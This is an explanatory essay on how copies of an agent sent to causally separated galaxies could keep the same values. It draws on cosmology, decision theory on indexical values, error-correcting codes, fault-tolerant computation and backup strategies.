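# Keeping values consistent across copies of an agent that can never communicate again

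## Copies of one agent that can never exchange another message

An agent is anything that has goals and picks its actions to serve them. If the agent is a program, it can copy itself, and the copies can carry on its work in places the original will never visit. As long as the copies can communicate, they can tell one of them if its values start to change. Once they lose contact for good, they can no longer check on each other, and it becomes unclear what would keep their values from drifting apart and how well they could act together. Philosophers and computer scientists have worked on parts of this problem for decades, mostly with other cases in mind.

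Suppose an agent on Earth makes a thousand copies of itself and launches each one toward a different distant galaxy. The copies have the same program and instructions, and differ only in their serial numbers, from 1 to 1,000. Each must settle the galaxy it reaches, build what it needs there, and work for billions of years toward the goals the sender had at launch. After some date, no signal can pass between any two copies.

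A *copy*, or instance, is one of several running agents that started from the same program, data and values. An agent's *values* are whatever determines how it ranks outcomes; many writers call them goals. For example, a copy might prefer leaving a living planet alone to mining it for metal. *Value drift* is a change in an agent's values that its earlier self would not have endorsed. The copy's values would have drifted if it stopped caring whether planets are alive and would have objected to that change at launch. Learning that a particular planet is lifeless may change what the copy does there without changing its values. Copying errors can cause drift. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) mentions the worry that self-replicating probes would turn destructive as errors built up in their programs. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Ord (2021) lists drift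 and extinction among the dangers facing a civilisation spread over many galaxies. He suggests that if its values changed enough, people might be tempted to say that the original civilisation had not survived.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation an agent might make, such as "mine the planet if it is dead, and leave it if it is alive or if you can't tell." Two copies following the same policy can act differently because they observe different things. *Expected value* is the average worth of an action's possible results, weighted by probability. A project with a one-in-four chance of yielding 100 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 25. *Coordination* means choosing actions that fit together, which sometimes requires all the copies to do the same thing and sometimes requires them to do different things.

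### A shared past and no shared future

Two copies of an agent are in *causal separation* when they share a past but nothing either does from now on can affect the other. This can happen because the expansion of space is speeding up, so light sent between copies that are far enough apart never arrives. Distance alone would not separate them, since in a universe that neither expanded nor ended, light from either copy would eventually reach the other.

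Gravity holds together galaxies and small clusters of galaxies, such as the Milky Way's Local Group. The space between these groups expands, and wider gaps grow faster. Beyond a certain distance, which cosmologists call the *cosmic event horizon*, a light signal never arrives. Davis (2026), in *The Expanding Universe*, puts galaxies with a redshift of about 1.8, whose light has been stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength, at the horizon today. Astronomers see these galaxies by light that left them billions of years ago and will never see them as they are now. The history *A Cosmic Archipelago* quotes the physicist Arthur Eddington, who expected each galaxy to become "a self-contained universe uninfluenced by anything outside it" more than half a century before anyone measured the acceleration of the expansion.

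Ord puts the horizon at 16.5 billion light years. This is a *comoving* distance, measured on an imaginary grid that stretches along with space, so that a galaxy roughly keeps its place on it. The grid is scaled to match distances today. On this grid, the region that anyone on Earth can still affect shrinks by about a light year every year, and about three galaxies leave it each year. In roughly 150 billion years, every group of galaxies will be isolated from the others. Ord calls the time before that the era of connection and the time after it the era of isolation.

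Friedman, Kaiser and Gallicchio (2018), in *The Shared Causal Pasts and Futures of Cosmological Events*, give an exact test for any pair of events. They use *conformal time*, a clock that advances in step with the comoving distance light covers. Since light covers only a finite stretch of the grid even in an infinite future, this clock has a last reading. They calculate it as 62.9 billion years, and the clock now stands at 46.2. Let event A happen in one galaxy and event B in another, with A no earlier than B. Write $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ for their conformal times, $\tau_\infty$ for the last reading and $\chi$ for the comoving distance between them, in matching units. A signal takes $\chi$ on this clock to cross the gap, so:

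- if $\chi < \tau_\infty - \tau_A$, each can signal the other;
- if $\tau_\infty - \tau_A < \chi < \tau_\infty - \tau_B$, B can signal A's galaxy but A can never signal B's;
- if $\chi > \tau_\infty - \tau_B$, neither signal ever arrives.

Some earlier event could have influenced both A and B, at any time since the Big Bang, if $\chi < \tau_A + \tau_B$. Friedman and his co-authors put the two conditions together to get the case of a shared past without a shared future:

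$$\tau_\infty - \tau_B < \chi < \tau_A + \tau_B$$

For copies of one agent the right-hand side holds trivially, since the copying itself lies in both their pasts. Everything turns on the left.

In *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2022) treats the distance light can still cover, 16.6 billion light years by his figures, as a limited supply that flights and messages both use up. By this method, a ship travelling at half the speed of light to a galaxy 7 billion light years away uses up 14 billion, because light could have gone that far in the meantime. Suppose two copies in the fleet make this trip in opposite directions. They arrive 14 billion light years apart with only 2.6 billion left, so nothing either sends from then on can reach the other. The last messages that will get through leave when each ship is 3.2 billion light years out,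 a little less than halfway.

A copy would observe nothing special at the moment when contact with another becomes impossible. Ord explains that events in a galaxy moving out of reach appear from here to slow down, approaching the moment of departure but never quite getting there, while the light grows dimmer and redder. A copy listening for another would receive an ever slower and fainter transmission, and would have to work out from the cosmology that an answer was no longer possible.

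Ord also describes a stricter kind of separation, in which the futures of two events never overlap. This matters if copies send things out from their galaxies. Two copies 20 billion light years apart today could not signal each other, but each could still reach a galaxy midway between them and interfere there with whatever the other had sent. The two copies in the example are 14 billion light years apart and can each reach only 2.6 billion light years, so nothing sent by one can ever meet anything sent by the other.

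These results assume that dark energy, whatever drives the acceleration, stays constant. Physicists describe it by a number $w$, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. Heyl (2013), in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, calculates that a traveller's reach grows as $w$ rises above −1 and becomes unlimited at −1/3. There is some dispute over whether dark energy is constant. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026), whose title refers to the standard model of cosmology, puts the evidence for change at 3.2 to 3.4 standard deviations, down from 4.2 before updates to the supernova data, and still calls it convincing. Efstathiou (2026), in *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations*, finds only a mild preference for evolving dark energy, of two to three standard deviations, in the galaxy surveys and the microwave background,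 and warns that small discrepancies between supernova samples can look like evolving dark energy. If dark energy is fading, endless expansion is no longer certain, and Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions the remote possibility that the universe collapses again. The fleet's isolation might then be very long but not permanent. The example would fail as a forecast, but one could still ask what copies should do if they cannot communicate for any other reason.

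### Delay, one-way orders and strangers

Delay alone is a much milder condition than permanent loss of contact. Olson counts how many messages a colony and its home galaxy could exchange, each answering the last, before the end of time. For NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, at about 6 million light years, he gets roughly 2,770. For the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, at 230 million light years, the number is about 70, and within the Local Group there is no limit. A copy in NGC 300 would wait about 12 million years for a reply, but if its values had begun to drift, those at home could find out and do something about it.

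The fleet passes through a period of one-way contact before it loses contact entirely. The ship bound for a galaxy 7 billion light years away sends the last report that will ever reach home when it is about 5.5 billion light years out. The sender at home can keep sending orders after the ship until 9.6 billion of the 16.6 billion light years in the budget have gone, and some of these orders will arrive after the copy has settled. For a long stretch, then, the copy can receive orders but cannot answer them. By Heyl's figures, a rocket can reach a galaxy at redshift 1.7 if it never needs to report back, but only 0.65 if it does. A sender could instruct its copies to obey any orders that reach them, which would let it correct mistakes it had noticed at home, but not a fault that had appeared only in a copy, since it would never learn of it.

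Some agents may never have had any contact. Friedman and his co-authors calculate that two objects on opposite sides of the sky, both at redshifts above 3.65, had not influenced each other before they emitted the light now reaching us, and that nothing since the Big Bang had influenced both. Agents in two such places could not have agreed on anything, though they could perhaps reason about each other in general terms.

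### What the copies take with them

Copies that have lost contact still share everything they had in common before, including their code. Copy 12 can predict what copy 700 would do on seeing a certain kind of star by working out what it would do itself, and it will usually be right as long as neither program has changed. It also knows how the other copies' hardware works and where it tends to fail.

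The sender can also give the copies a common plan before launch, with different instructions for different serial numbers or discoveries. It can give them common random numbers too. If every ship carries the same long list of random digits, and the plan is to consult the five-thousandth digit in the billionth year, all the copies will make the same random choice without communicating. The date must be one that each copy can read off its own clock.

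Once contact ends, the copies can get no news of one another. Copy 12 knows what copy 700 was like when they were last in touch and what it was supposed to do next, but not what it has found since or whether it still exists. Ord therefore argues that the outposts must be set off in a good direction during the era of connection, so that they go on pursuing the civilisation's ends after they are cut off. Neighbouring groups of galaxies would have time to exchange hundreds of round-trip messages first, but copies at the far edge of the fleet's range would have to set out with nearly everything they need.

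Olson observes that an agent whose goals concerned only its home galaxy would gain nothing from colonies that can never signal home, and would presumably not expand beyond the distance from which a signal can return. Sending the fleet makes sense only if the sender cares what happens in places it will never see, which Olson compares to caring about descendants too remote to meet.

### Same values, same behaviour, a good joint result

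Asking whether the copies will "stay consistent" conflates three different aims: that they keep the same values, that they behave the same way, and that together they produce a result that is good by the sender's values.

Copies with the same values can behave differently. Suppose copy 12 and copy 700 both still prefer to leave living planets alone. Copy 12 finds no life in its galaxy and mines everything it can, while copy 700 finds its galaxy full of life and mines almost nothing. Anyone who could watch both would think one of them had gone wrong. Similar behaviour doesn't show that values have stayed the same, either. Olson notes that a civilisation could keep expanding in the same way while its goals drifted, provided each newly settled galaxy had its own reason to settle the next.

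Copies that behave alike can still produce a bad joint result. Suppose a thousand ships each carry one copy of the agent, the genetic records of a forest and a coral reef, and equipment to revive only one of the two. The sender wants both to exist somewhere, and every copy keeps this value perfectly. But the copies also reason identically, and because the forest is slightly easier to revive, they all revive the forest and none revives the reef. One line in the instructions telling even-numbered copies to revive the reef would have prevented this by making the copies behave differently.

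## When two copies count as having the same values

The thousand copies that all revived the forest wanted the same thing. Suppose the sender had instead given each of them the goal "my own happiness". Every copy would store the same three words, but each would want itself to be happy, so copy 12 and copy 700 would compete for the better ship before launch. Whether they have the same values depends on whether one compares the data they store, how they behave in identical situations, whether they endorse each other's choices, or how they rank *whole-world outcomes* (complete histories of everything that happens anywhere).

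### Identical data

Data are the easiest thing to compare, since a copy can check its stored goals against a record from launch without hearing from anyone. The two happiness-seekers would pass this check and still be rivals, because "my own" refers to whoever holds the goal. Philosophers call words such as "I", "here" and "now" *indexicals*, because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. An *indexical value* refers to its holder in the same way. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, compares two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. A commenter on Dai's essay *Where do selfish values come from?* draws a comparison with computing, where a stored number that marks a position in one machine's files will mark different data on a machine with different files.

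Copies can also store different data and still have the same values. Copy 700 might compress its goals into a new format, or fill its memory with maps of its galaxy, and still rank every outcome as before.

An "I" in a copy's beliefs or orders does no harm, because copies come into conflict only if the "I" is in their goal itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) recounts the philosopher John Perry's example of a bear attacking one of two hikers. The hikers agree on every relevant fact, including which of them the bear is attacking, yet one curls up into a ball and the other runs for help. Each has to know which hiker he is before he can act sensibly. Similarly, copies 12 and 13 must read their own numbers to follow the order about the reef, and they then do different things toward the same goal.

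Moral philosophers call a rule *agent-relative* if it gives different agents different ultimate aims, and *agent-neutral* if it gives them all the same ones. Hammerton (2018), in *Distinguishing Agent-Relativity from Agent-Neutrality*, examines a test by McNaughton and Rawling, who write rules in the form "every $x$ must ensure that […]". A rule is agent-relative if the brackets cannot be filled without mentioning $x$, as in "every $x$ must ensure that [$x$ is happy]". Hammerton objects that some rules, such as "do not kill", do not fit this form. A gunman who shoots at a president and misses has followed that rule, but he has not followed the rule "ensure that you do not kill".

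Hammerton classes "do not kill" as agent-relative, and the same goes for "do not destroy living planets". A copy with this rule must refuse to destroy one living planet even if destroying it is the only way to stop another agent from destroying five. To give all its copies the same aim, a sender would have to write something like "minimize the number of living planets that anyone destroys".

### Identical behaviour

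In identical situations, the two happiness-seekers each take the better ship for themselves, so copies can behave identically and still have opposed interests. Identical behaviour can also hide a difference in values when the copies have no chance to act on it. Suppose copy 12 cares about living planets everywhere, while copy 700 cares only about those in "my own galaxy". Once they are causally separated, neither can affect any other galaxy, so they may act alike for billions of years. But before launch, copy 700 might have taken fuel from a ship bound for a galaxy with more life.

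Even a full record of a copy's behaviour leaves its values uncertain. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) includes a result that nobody can work out an agent's preferences from its behaviour without assumptions about how it plans. A copy that always avoids living planets may value them, or it may want to mine them but plan so badly that it never does.

Armstrong describes a bet where some selfish copies choose differently from altruistic ones and others do not. A machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one copy, with equal probability of it being the one Armstrong calls Sleeping Beauty or the one he calls Snow White. If it lands tails, the machine creates both, in identical rooms. No copy can tell how the coin landed. Each may pay £$x$ for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Since the copies reason identically, either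 all of them buy or none does.

A *total altruist* adds up the winnings of all copies, while an *average altruist* divides that sum by the number of copies that exist. Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfishness. A *physically selfish* Sleeping Beauty cares about one particular body, so she doesn't care about a world that contains only Snow White. A *psychologically selfish* Sleeping Beauty counts whichever copy exists after heads as herself, because the copies' minds are identical, but she still ignores the other copy after tails. The table shows how much buying is worth from Sleeping Beauty's point of view.

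| Kind of copy | Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists (probability 1/4) | Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | Tails, both exist (1/2) | Expected worth | Buys below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total altruist | $-x$ | $-x$ | $2-2x$ | $1-\tfrac{3}{2}x$ | £2/3 |
| Average altruist | $-x$ | $-x$ | $1-x$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}-x$ | £1/2 |
| Physically selfish | $-x$ | $0$ | $1-x$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{3}{4}x$ | £2/3 |
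| Psychologically selfish | $-x$ | $-x$ | $1-x$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}-x$ | £1/2 |

At a price of 60p, total altruists buy because they expect to gain 10p, and physically selfish copies buy because they expect to gain 5p. Psychologically selfish copies refuse because they would expect to lose 10p. Someone who saw only this bet could not tell total altruists from physically selfish copies, even though a physically selfish copy would take a pound from its twin and a total altruist would not care which copy had it. The figures for selfish copies also assume that each may treat its twin's decision as tied to its own, which some decision theorists dispute.

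In an earlier version of the paper, Armstrong said that all selfish copies would pay up to £1/2. The pseudonymous Beluga argued for £2/3 in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*. Beluga supposes that each room contains a gnome before the toss, and that the gnome will adopt the goals of anyone who appears there. A copy is twice as likely to appear in a given room after tails as after heads, so a gnome that sees one should put the chance of tails at two-thirds and advise paying up to £2/3. Beluga's answer is right for physically selfish copies, and Armstrong now gives both answers. He concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents that can change their definition of it will have reason to do so. A sender who stored only the words "my own happiness" would not know how its copies would bet.

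### Rivalry between perfect copies

Brcic and Yampolskiy base an argument on this kind of rivalry. Clones can arise when an agent moves across a network and nobody deletes the original, or when a broken connection splits one system into separate agents running the same code. If the agent was self-interested, each clone now wants the same scarce resource for itself, and neither can perfectly control the other. Brcic and Yampolskiy only sketch a proof, which assumes that the clones draw on one limited supply and that each is self-interested, meaning that it computes its reward entirely from private information. An agent that counted new clones as part of itself could stay on good terms with them, but it would have to recognise them and might mistake impostors for clones.

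Before launch, the copies in the fleet divide up a limited supply of ships and fuel. After separation, no copy can reach anything that another could use, so selfish copies would stop competing. But the sender would have a thousand galaxies, each run for the benefit of one inhabitant.

The definition of self-interest fits the fleet less well. A copy that has lost contact has only private information, so by this definition it would be self-interested even if it cared about every galaxy equally. But an agent can care about things it has no information on. Another commenter on Dai's essay gives the example of caring how many ducks are in a faraway pond. This is different from caring only about one's own estimate of the number, which a drug could raise.

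### Endorsement of each other's choices

Perhaps two copies have the same values if each would leave the other as it is. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) makes this precise by saying that one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity to make any of a particular set of modifications to it, the first agent would prefer to make none. The happiness-seekers rightly fail this test, since copy 12 would rewrite copy 700 to serve copy 12.

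Copies that share all their values can also fail this test. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets having done so, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second try. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. Suppose that on each try it assigns probability $p$ to pressing red on the other try. Pressing red is then worth $5p$ dollars and pressing green $10(1-p)$. If $p$ is above two-thirds, red is worth more, so the agent presses red both times and gets $5. Both choices served the same goal, yet an agent that foresaw this would want to reprogram itself to press green.

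A false belief can have the same effect. If copy 700's instruments fail to detect life on a planet and it starts mining, copy 12 would want to stop it, though both want to spare living planets. So whether one copy endorses another's choices depends on beliefs and coordination as well as values. Endorsement works better as a test of changes in values, and the definition of value drift uses it that way.

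### Ranking whole worlds

Comparing two copies' rankings requires first replacing every indexical, such as "my", with a name. If both copies have the goal "my happiness", copy 12's goal becomes "the happiness of copy 12" and copy 700's becomes "the happiness of copy 700". Copy 12 then ranks a world in which only copy 12 is happy above one in which only copy 700 is, and copy 700 ranks them in the opposite order, so by this criterion their values differ.

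A commenter on Beluga's essay does the same for the coupon bet. Write $m_B$ and $m_C$ for the money in rooms B and C. The total altruist's goal is $m_B + m_C$, and the average altruist's is that sum divided by the number of copies. A selfish copy in room B wants only $m_B$. Swapping B and C leaves both altruists' goals unchanged but turns the selfish goal into $m_C$. Two copies with a goal that contains "me" rank outcomes the same way only if this swap leaves the goal unchanged.

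Copies can have the same ranking without being impartial. They might all agree that copy 12's happiness counts double, in which case even copy 700 would put copy 12's happiness ahead of its own. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which tells an agent to follow the policy that looked best before it made its observations, allows this. Wei Dai, who proposed the theory, points out that an agent using it can give its copies unequal weights, provided that the weights stay fixed whatever it observes. Dai's essay describes an agent that breaks this condition. It starts out caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same. A thousand copies of this agent would agree at launch but disagree once they read their serial numbers.

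Two copies have the same values only if they rank gambles as well as outcomes in the same order, because they have to choose under uncertainty. Suppose copy 12 values living planets in proportion to their number and copy 700 in proportion to the square root of their number. Both prefer more planets to fewer, but they can still choose differently between gambles. If each can either save 25 planets for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving 100, copy 12 compares 25 with about 33 and gambles, while copy 700 compares 5 with about 3.3 and takes the certain 25.

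The drawback of this criterion is that nobody can observe a ranking directly. One has to infer it from a copy's data and behaviour, and from assumptions about how it plans.

### Taking "me" out before launch

Some selfish agents have a selfish reason to change their values before being copied. In an example from the discussion of Dai's (2023) essay *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, an egoist is about to be copied, and one of the two copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist would prefer that this copy choose the two units, but the copy will take the one if it is still an egoist. Dai says in the essay that indexical values are not "reflectively consistent", meaning that an agent that has them and thinks them over will want to replace them.

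It is less clear what should replace words like "me". If the sender puts in its own name before copying itself, all the copies will work for the happiness of someone on Earth whom they will soon be unable to affect. If each copy puts in its own name after the copying, the copies will have a thousand different rankings. The sender could write "the happiness of all my copies" instead. Armstrong notes that an agent can be unselfish towards its copies and selfish towards everyone else. For example, it would rather have a chocolate bar than let Cinderella have it, but doesn't mind which of its copies gets it. The sender must still choose between total and average happiness, because "my own happiness" only ever had to cover one agent. A copy that cares about the total has reason to make more copies if they would be happy, while one that cares about the average has reason to do so only if they would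 be happier than the rest.

The rewriting removes any special concern a copy had for itself. Copy 12 would now let itself be switched off if two other copies gained slightly more than it lost. This changes nothing for a goal like sparing living planets, which never referred to the holder. For a person, or a copy of a person, it might remove much of what they cared about. Dai thinks people do seem to have indexical values, and that UDT simply assumes they don't, since its way of writing down values cannot refer to "me". He lists what to do about this as an open problem. In the earlier essay he considers two remedies for a selfish person but does not choose between them. The person could freeze their values as they are, or rewind them to before their first observation, when they were not yet selfish.

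A reply to Dai's 2023 post argues that committing in advance to care about one's copies is always sensible, and that failing to do so is irrational. The egoist's example supports this for an agent that has not been copied yet. But it gives an agent that already exists as copy 12 no selfish reason to care about the other copies, so the sender should do any rewriting of values before making the copies.

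From here on, two copies have *the same values* if they rank all whole-world outcomes, and all gambles over those outcomes, in the same order. Before comparing their rankings, we replace every "I", "here" and "now" in their goals with the name of what it refers to.

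## Copying and storing values without errors

Each copy in the fleet leaves with the same record of its values. If the goals contain no "I" or "here" and every copy interprets them the same way, all the copies will rank outcomes identically as long as their records stay the same. But a single wrong bit can change a ranking. For example, if a copy stores "leave living planets alone" as a 1 and "mine them" as a 0, flipping that bit reverses the rule.

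A short list of rules would be easy to protect but would leave many cases open. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which examines whether advanced AI could pursue fixed goals for millions of years, gives the example of the Bible, whose authors did not record enough of their views for anyone to know what they would have thought about new technologies. Forethought suggests storing a whole mind, either an emulated human brain or an artificial one, and asking it about each new case, though such a record would be very long.

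### Voting and error-correcting codes

The simplest protection is to store each bit several times and take the majority value. These duplicates are called *replicas* here, to distinguish them from the copies of the agent. If each of three replicas flips independently with probability $p$, the majority is wrong with probability about $3p^2$. If $p$ is one in a thousand, that is three in a million. Five replicas reduce it to about $10p^3$, or one in a hundred million.

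An *error-correcting code* can protect data with less storage than full copies need, by adding check bits that each depend on several data bits. The Hamming (7,4) code, for example, adds three check bits to every four data bits $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The first check bit makes the number of 1s even in the group made up of $a$, $b$, $d$ and itself. The second does the same for $a$, $c$, $d$, and the third for $b$, $c$, $d$. If $a$ flips, the number of 1s becomes odd in the first two groups and stays even in the third. No other single flip has this effect, so the computer can identify the error and flip $a$ back. The code uses seven bits to store four data bits, while storing them three times would take twelve. However, it can't correct two flips among the same seven bits.

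Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* gives the general rule. Let $d$ now be the smallest number of places in which two valid codewords differ. A code can correct $e$ errors in a block if $d \geq 2e+1$, because the damaged word is still closer to the right codeword than to any other. The Hamming code has a $d$ of 3, so it can correct one error. Spacecraft often use a Reed–Solomon code, which treats eight bits at a time as one symbol. It adds 32 check symbols to every 223 data symbols, which takes 14% more storage, and can repair any 16 damaged symbols. A damaged symbol counts as one error however many of its bits are wrong, so this code copes well with damage to several neighbouring bits at once.

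Claude Shannon's *noisy-channel theorem* of 1948 sets the limit on what codes can do. If each stored bit flips with probability $p$, the *capacity* of the memory is

$$C = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

As long as a code stores less than $C$ bits of data per bit of memory, its designer can make the chance of an error as small as desired by using longer blocks. When 1% of bits flip, $C$ is about 0.92, so about 9% more storage is enough in principle for any reliability short of perfection. The theorem doesn't show how to build such codes, but Forethought notes that the best ones today come close to the limit. When half of all bits flip, $C$ is zero and nothing can recover the data. A copy therefore has to read and correct its memory regularly, before too many errors build up.

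### Computing with parts that fail

A copy must also act on its record, and a faulty processor can turn a correct record into a wrong decision. In 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to compute reliably with components that sometimes fail. His method replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that carry the same bit, and each logic gate with a row of gates that do the same job on different wires.

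This would not be enough by itself, because a wrong bit that enters one gate often comes out as a wrong bit for the next. So a restoring stage follows each step, in which every wire of a new bundle takes the majority of three wires picked at random from the old one. Let $x$ be the share of wrong wires, and suppose that each majority gate errs with probability $\varepsilon$. The share of wrong wires afterwards is

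$$x' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3x^2 - 2x^3).$$

If the gates err 1% of the time and 10% of the wires are wrong, one restoring stage reduces the share of wrong wires to 3.7%, a second to 1.4% and a third to 1.1%. The share then stays near 1% however long the computation lasts. But if the gates err more than a sixth of the time, the bundle tends towards half 1s and half 0s, and the information is lost.

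According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023), von Neumann argued that a circuit of $N$ gates needs to grow by only a factor of about $\log(N/\delta)$ to keep the chance of a wrong result below $\delta$. Dobrushin and Ortyukov later proved this. Forethought describes a simpler scheme with similar overhead, which runs each part of a computation on several machines and passes on the most common output. A computation of $w$ steps then takes about $w \log w$ steps, so one of $10^{30}$ steps needs only twice as much redundancy per step as one of $10^{15}$.

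In *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, Gács (1986) objected that von Neumann had to assume perfect wiring. Von Neumann's bundles of wires cross in complicated patterns, so larger circuits need longer wires, which fail more often. Gács asked whether a machine could stay reliable if every part could err and had contact only with its neighbours. He used a *cellular automaton*, a row or grid of identical cells that all update by the same rule, which depends only on nearby cells.

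Simple majority voting can't reliably preserve a value stored in a row of cells. Suppose every cell should hold 0, and each repeatedly takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. A single 1 disappears at once, but an island of two adjacent 1s survives because each 1 has the other in its majority. Gács (2023) explains in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* that further errors make the ends of such an island wander at random while new islands appear elsewhere, until nothing is left of the original message.

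Toom found a rule that works on a grid. Each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. At the north-east corner of a square island of 1s, both neighbours are 0, so the corner cell becomes 0. This exposes new corners, and the island wears away. In a simulation that Gács shows, an island shrank even though 4% of updates went wrong and every error produced a 1.

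For a single row of cells, Gács needed a hierarchy. The cells form blocks, each block behaves like one cell of a larger automaton, and those larger cells form blocks in turn, so that higher levels can repair damage too large for the lower ones. The hierarchy exists only in the states of the cells, so errors can damage it too, and the rule must keep rebuilding it. *A local automaton for the 2D toric code* (2024) calls the design "extremely complicated" and notes that storing one bit becomes much simpler if an engineer can build the hierarchy into the hardware. Gács's result matters here mainly because it proves that a machine can keep itself in order without a supervisor or any part that never fails. A copy that has lost contact with everyone else has to do the same.

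His model assumes that a cell that makes an error works normally again at the next step, so it doesn't cover parts that break permanently. In the model, $n$ cells cannot hold even one bit for longer than a time exponential in $n$. Every memory of a fixed size therefore fails eventually, though making it slightly larger can make it last far longer.

### A petabyte for a billion years

A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* asked how much extra storage would keep a petabyte, or $8 \times 10^{15}$ bits, free of errors for a billion years. The reply, which Forethought links to, assumes plain majority voting, in which the computer resets all the replicas of each bit to the majority value once a day. It uses an error rate for ordinary computer memory of $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ flips per bit per day, or about one flip per bit every 180 million years.

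With $N = 2m-1$ replicas, a bit goes wrong if $m$ of them flip on the same day. The expected number of wrong bits is therefore about

$$B \times D \times \binom{N}{m} p^m,$$

where $B$ is the number of bits, $D$ the number of days (365 billion) and $p$ the daily chance of a flip. The formula doesn't apply to a single replica, which has no majority to restore it. Each bit then flips five or six times in a billion years, so its final value is no better than a coin toss.

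| Replicas per bit | Flips in one day that corrupt a bit | Wrong bits expected in a petabyte after a billion years | Copies with any wrong bit, out of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4,000 trillion (half of them) | All |
| 3 | 2 | 2 million | All |
| 5 | 3 | 0.0001 | About 100 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.000000000000005 | Almost certainly none |

The reply's arithmetic is correct, except that it gives roughly a million errors for three replicas, where the formula gives two million. With five replicas, a single petabyte has a 99.99% chance of surviving without an error. The reader asked about only one petabyte, but a sender has to worry about every copy. In the fleet of a thousand, the chance that at least one copy's record contains an error is about one in ten. Among a million copies, about 100 would have a record with an error. With seven replicas, the chance of a wrong bit anywhere among the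 million copies falls to about one in 200 million.

The copies cannot correct each other's errors. A million copies with five replicas each hold five million replicas of every bit, but each copy can take a majority vote only among its own five. If three of those flip on the same day, the copy will adopt the wrong value, even if the other 999,999 copies still have the right one. Sending more copies therefore makes it more likely that at least one goes wrong, unless each carries more replicas. Few extra replicas are needed, since adding two to each copy reduces the risk by a factor of about 20 billion.

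How often a copy resets its replicas matters as much. If a copy reset its five replicas once a year instead of once a day, it would end up with about 13 wrong bits per petabyte. More efficient codes could do the same job with much less storage, but they also need regular correction and working hardware. The reply assumes a civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces worn-out drives.

### Errors that strike together

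All these figures assume that errors are independent, so one replica's flip doesn't make another more likely. Forethought considers this fair for small hardware faults but not for larger accidents. A meteor that hits a computer destroys all the replicas inside it, whatever code they use. The agent can guard against this by keeping backups in distant places and replacing any that are lost. The reply to the reader assumes that each site has a 0.1% chance of destruction per day and that the agent replaces a lost backup within a day. With five sites, the chance of losing all of them on one day at some point in a billion years is about 0.04%. Among a million copies, about 365 would still lose everything, so each copy would need one or two more sites.

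Distance doesn't help against faults that the replicas share. The program that resets them might have a bug, or all the drives might come from one bad production run. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of a fault that corrupts all its replicas in the same way. Over a billion years, this adds up to 0.1%, or about 1,000 copies out of a million, whether each copy carries five replicas or seven.

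The copies also share faults. A bug that rewrites part of the record on a certain date would make the same change in every galaxy. The copies' values would still match one another, but they would no longer match the sender's. More replicas cannot fix a mistake that was there at launch, so the sender has to find it by testing, or send several independently written programs whose results can be compared.

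### How many backups for survival without end

Anything with a fixed chance of destruction in every century will eventually be destroyed, and this applies equally to a fixed number of backups. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, asked how fast the number of backups must grow to avoid this. Let $\mu$ be the chance of losing any one backup in a given period, and $N(t)$ the number of backups in period $t$. If losses are independent and survivors replace lost backups before the next period, the chance of surviving for ever is

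$$P = \prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\mu^{N(t)}\right).$$

If $N$ is constant, every factor is the same number below 1, so the product is zero. The product stays above zero if the sum of the terms $\mu^{N(t)}$ is finite. Sandberg and Armstrong show that logarithmic growth in $N$ is enough. If $N(t) = \log_a t$, then $\mu^{N(t)} = t^{\log_a \mu}$. The sum is finite if this exponent is below −1, which happens when $a$ is between 1 and $1/\mu$. If $a$ is above $1/\mu$, $N$ grows too slowly, so the sum is infinite and the product is zero.

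For example, suppose each backup has a one-in-ten chance of destruction per century, and the agent keeps $2\log_{10} t$ backups, rounded up, in century $t$. The chance of losing all of them in that century is then at most $1/t^2$. If the agent starts the count at century 100, with four backups, multiplying the survival chances for every century gives at least a 99% chance of never losing them all. After a billion years, it would need only 14 backups.

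Sandberg and Armstrong admit that shared risks would dominate in practice. The system that finds and replaces lost backups can itself fail, so they suggest using several independent systems, whose number also grows with the logarithm of time. Some risks would still affect everything at once. They mention that the accelerating expansion of space limits how much matter anyone can ever reach, and that matter itself may become too unstable to store information. A copy confined to one group of galaxies cannot keep adding backups forever, so it can survive for a very long time, but not endlessly.

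The backup scheme cannot work across the fleet, even though no accident can reach two separated galaxies, because somebody must notice and replace each lost copy. Nobody can do this across a horizon, so the number of surviving copies can only fall. The scheme also protects against destruction but not corruption. If a backup changes without anyone noticing, the agent may use it to replace good ones, so backups need error-correcting codes as well.

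### Machines that build their successors

A copy that works for billions of years will have to replace all its hardware many times, using factories that it must also replace. Kowald (2016) argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that such machines might deteriorate even if their data stayed perfect. He was trying to explain why nobody has found alien probes in the solar system, although self-replicating ones could cross the galaxy in a few million years.

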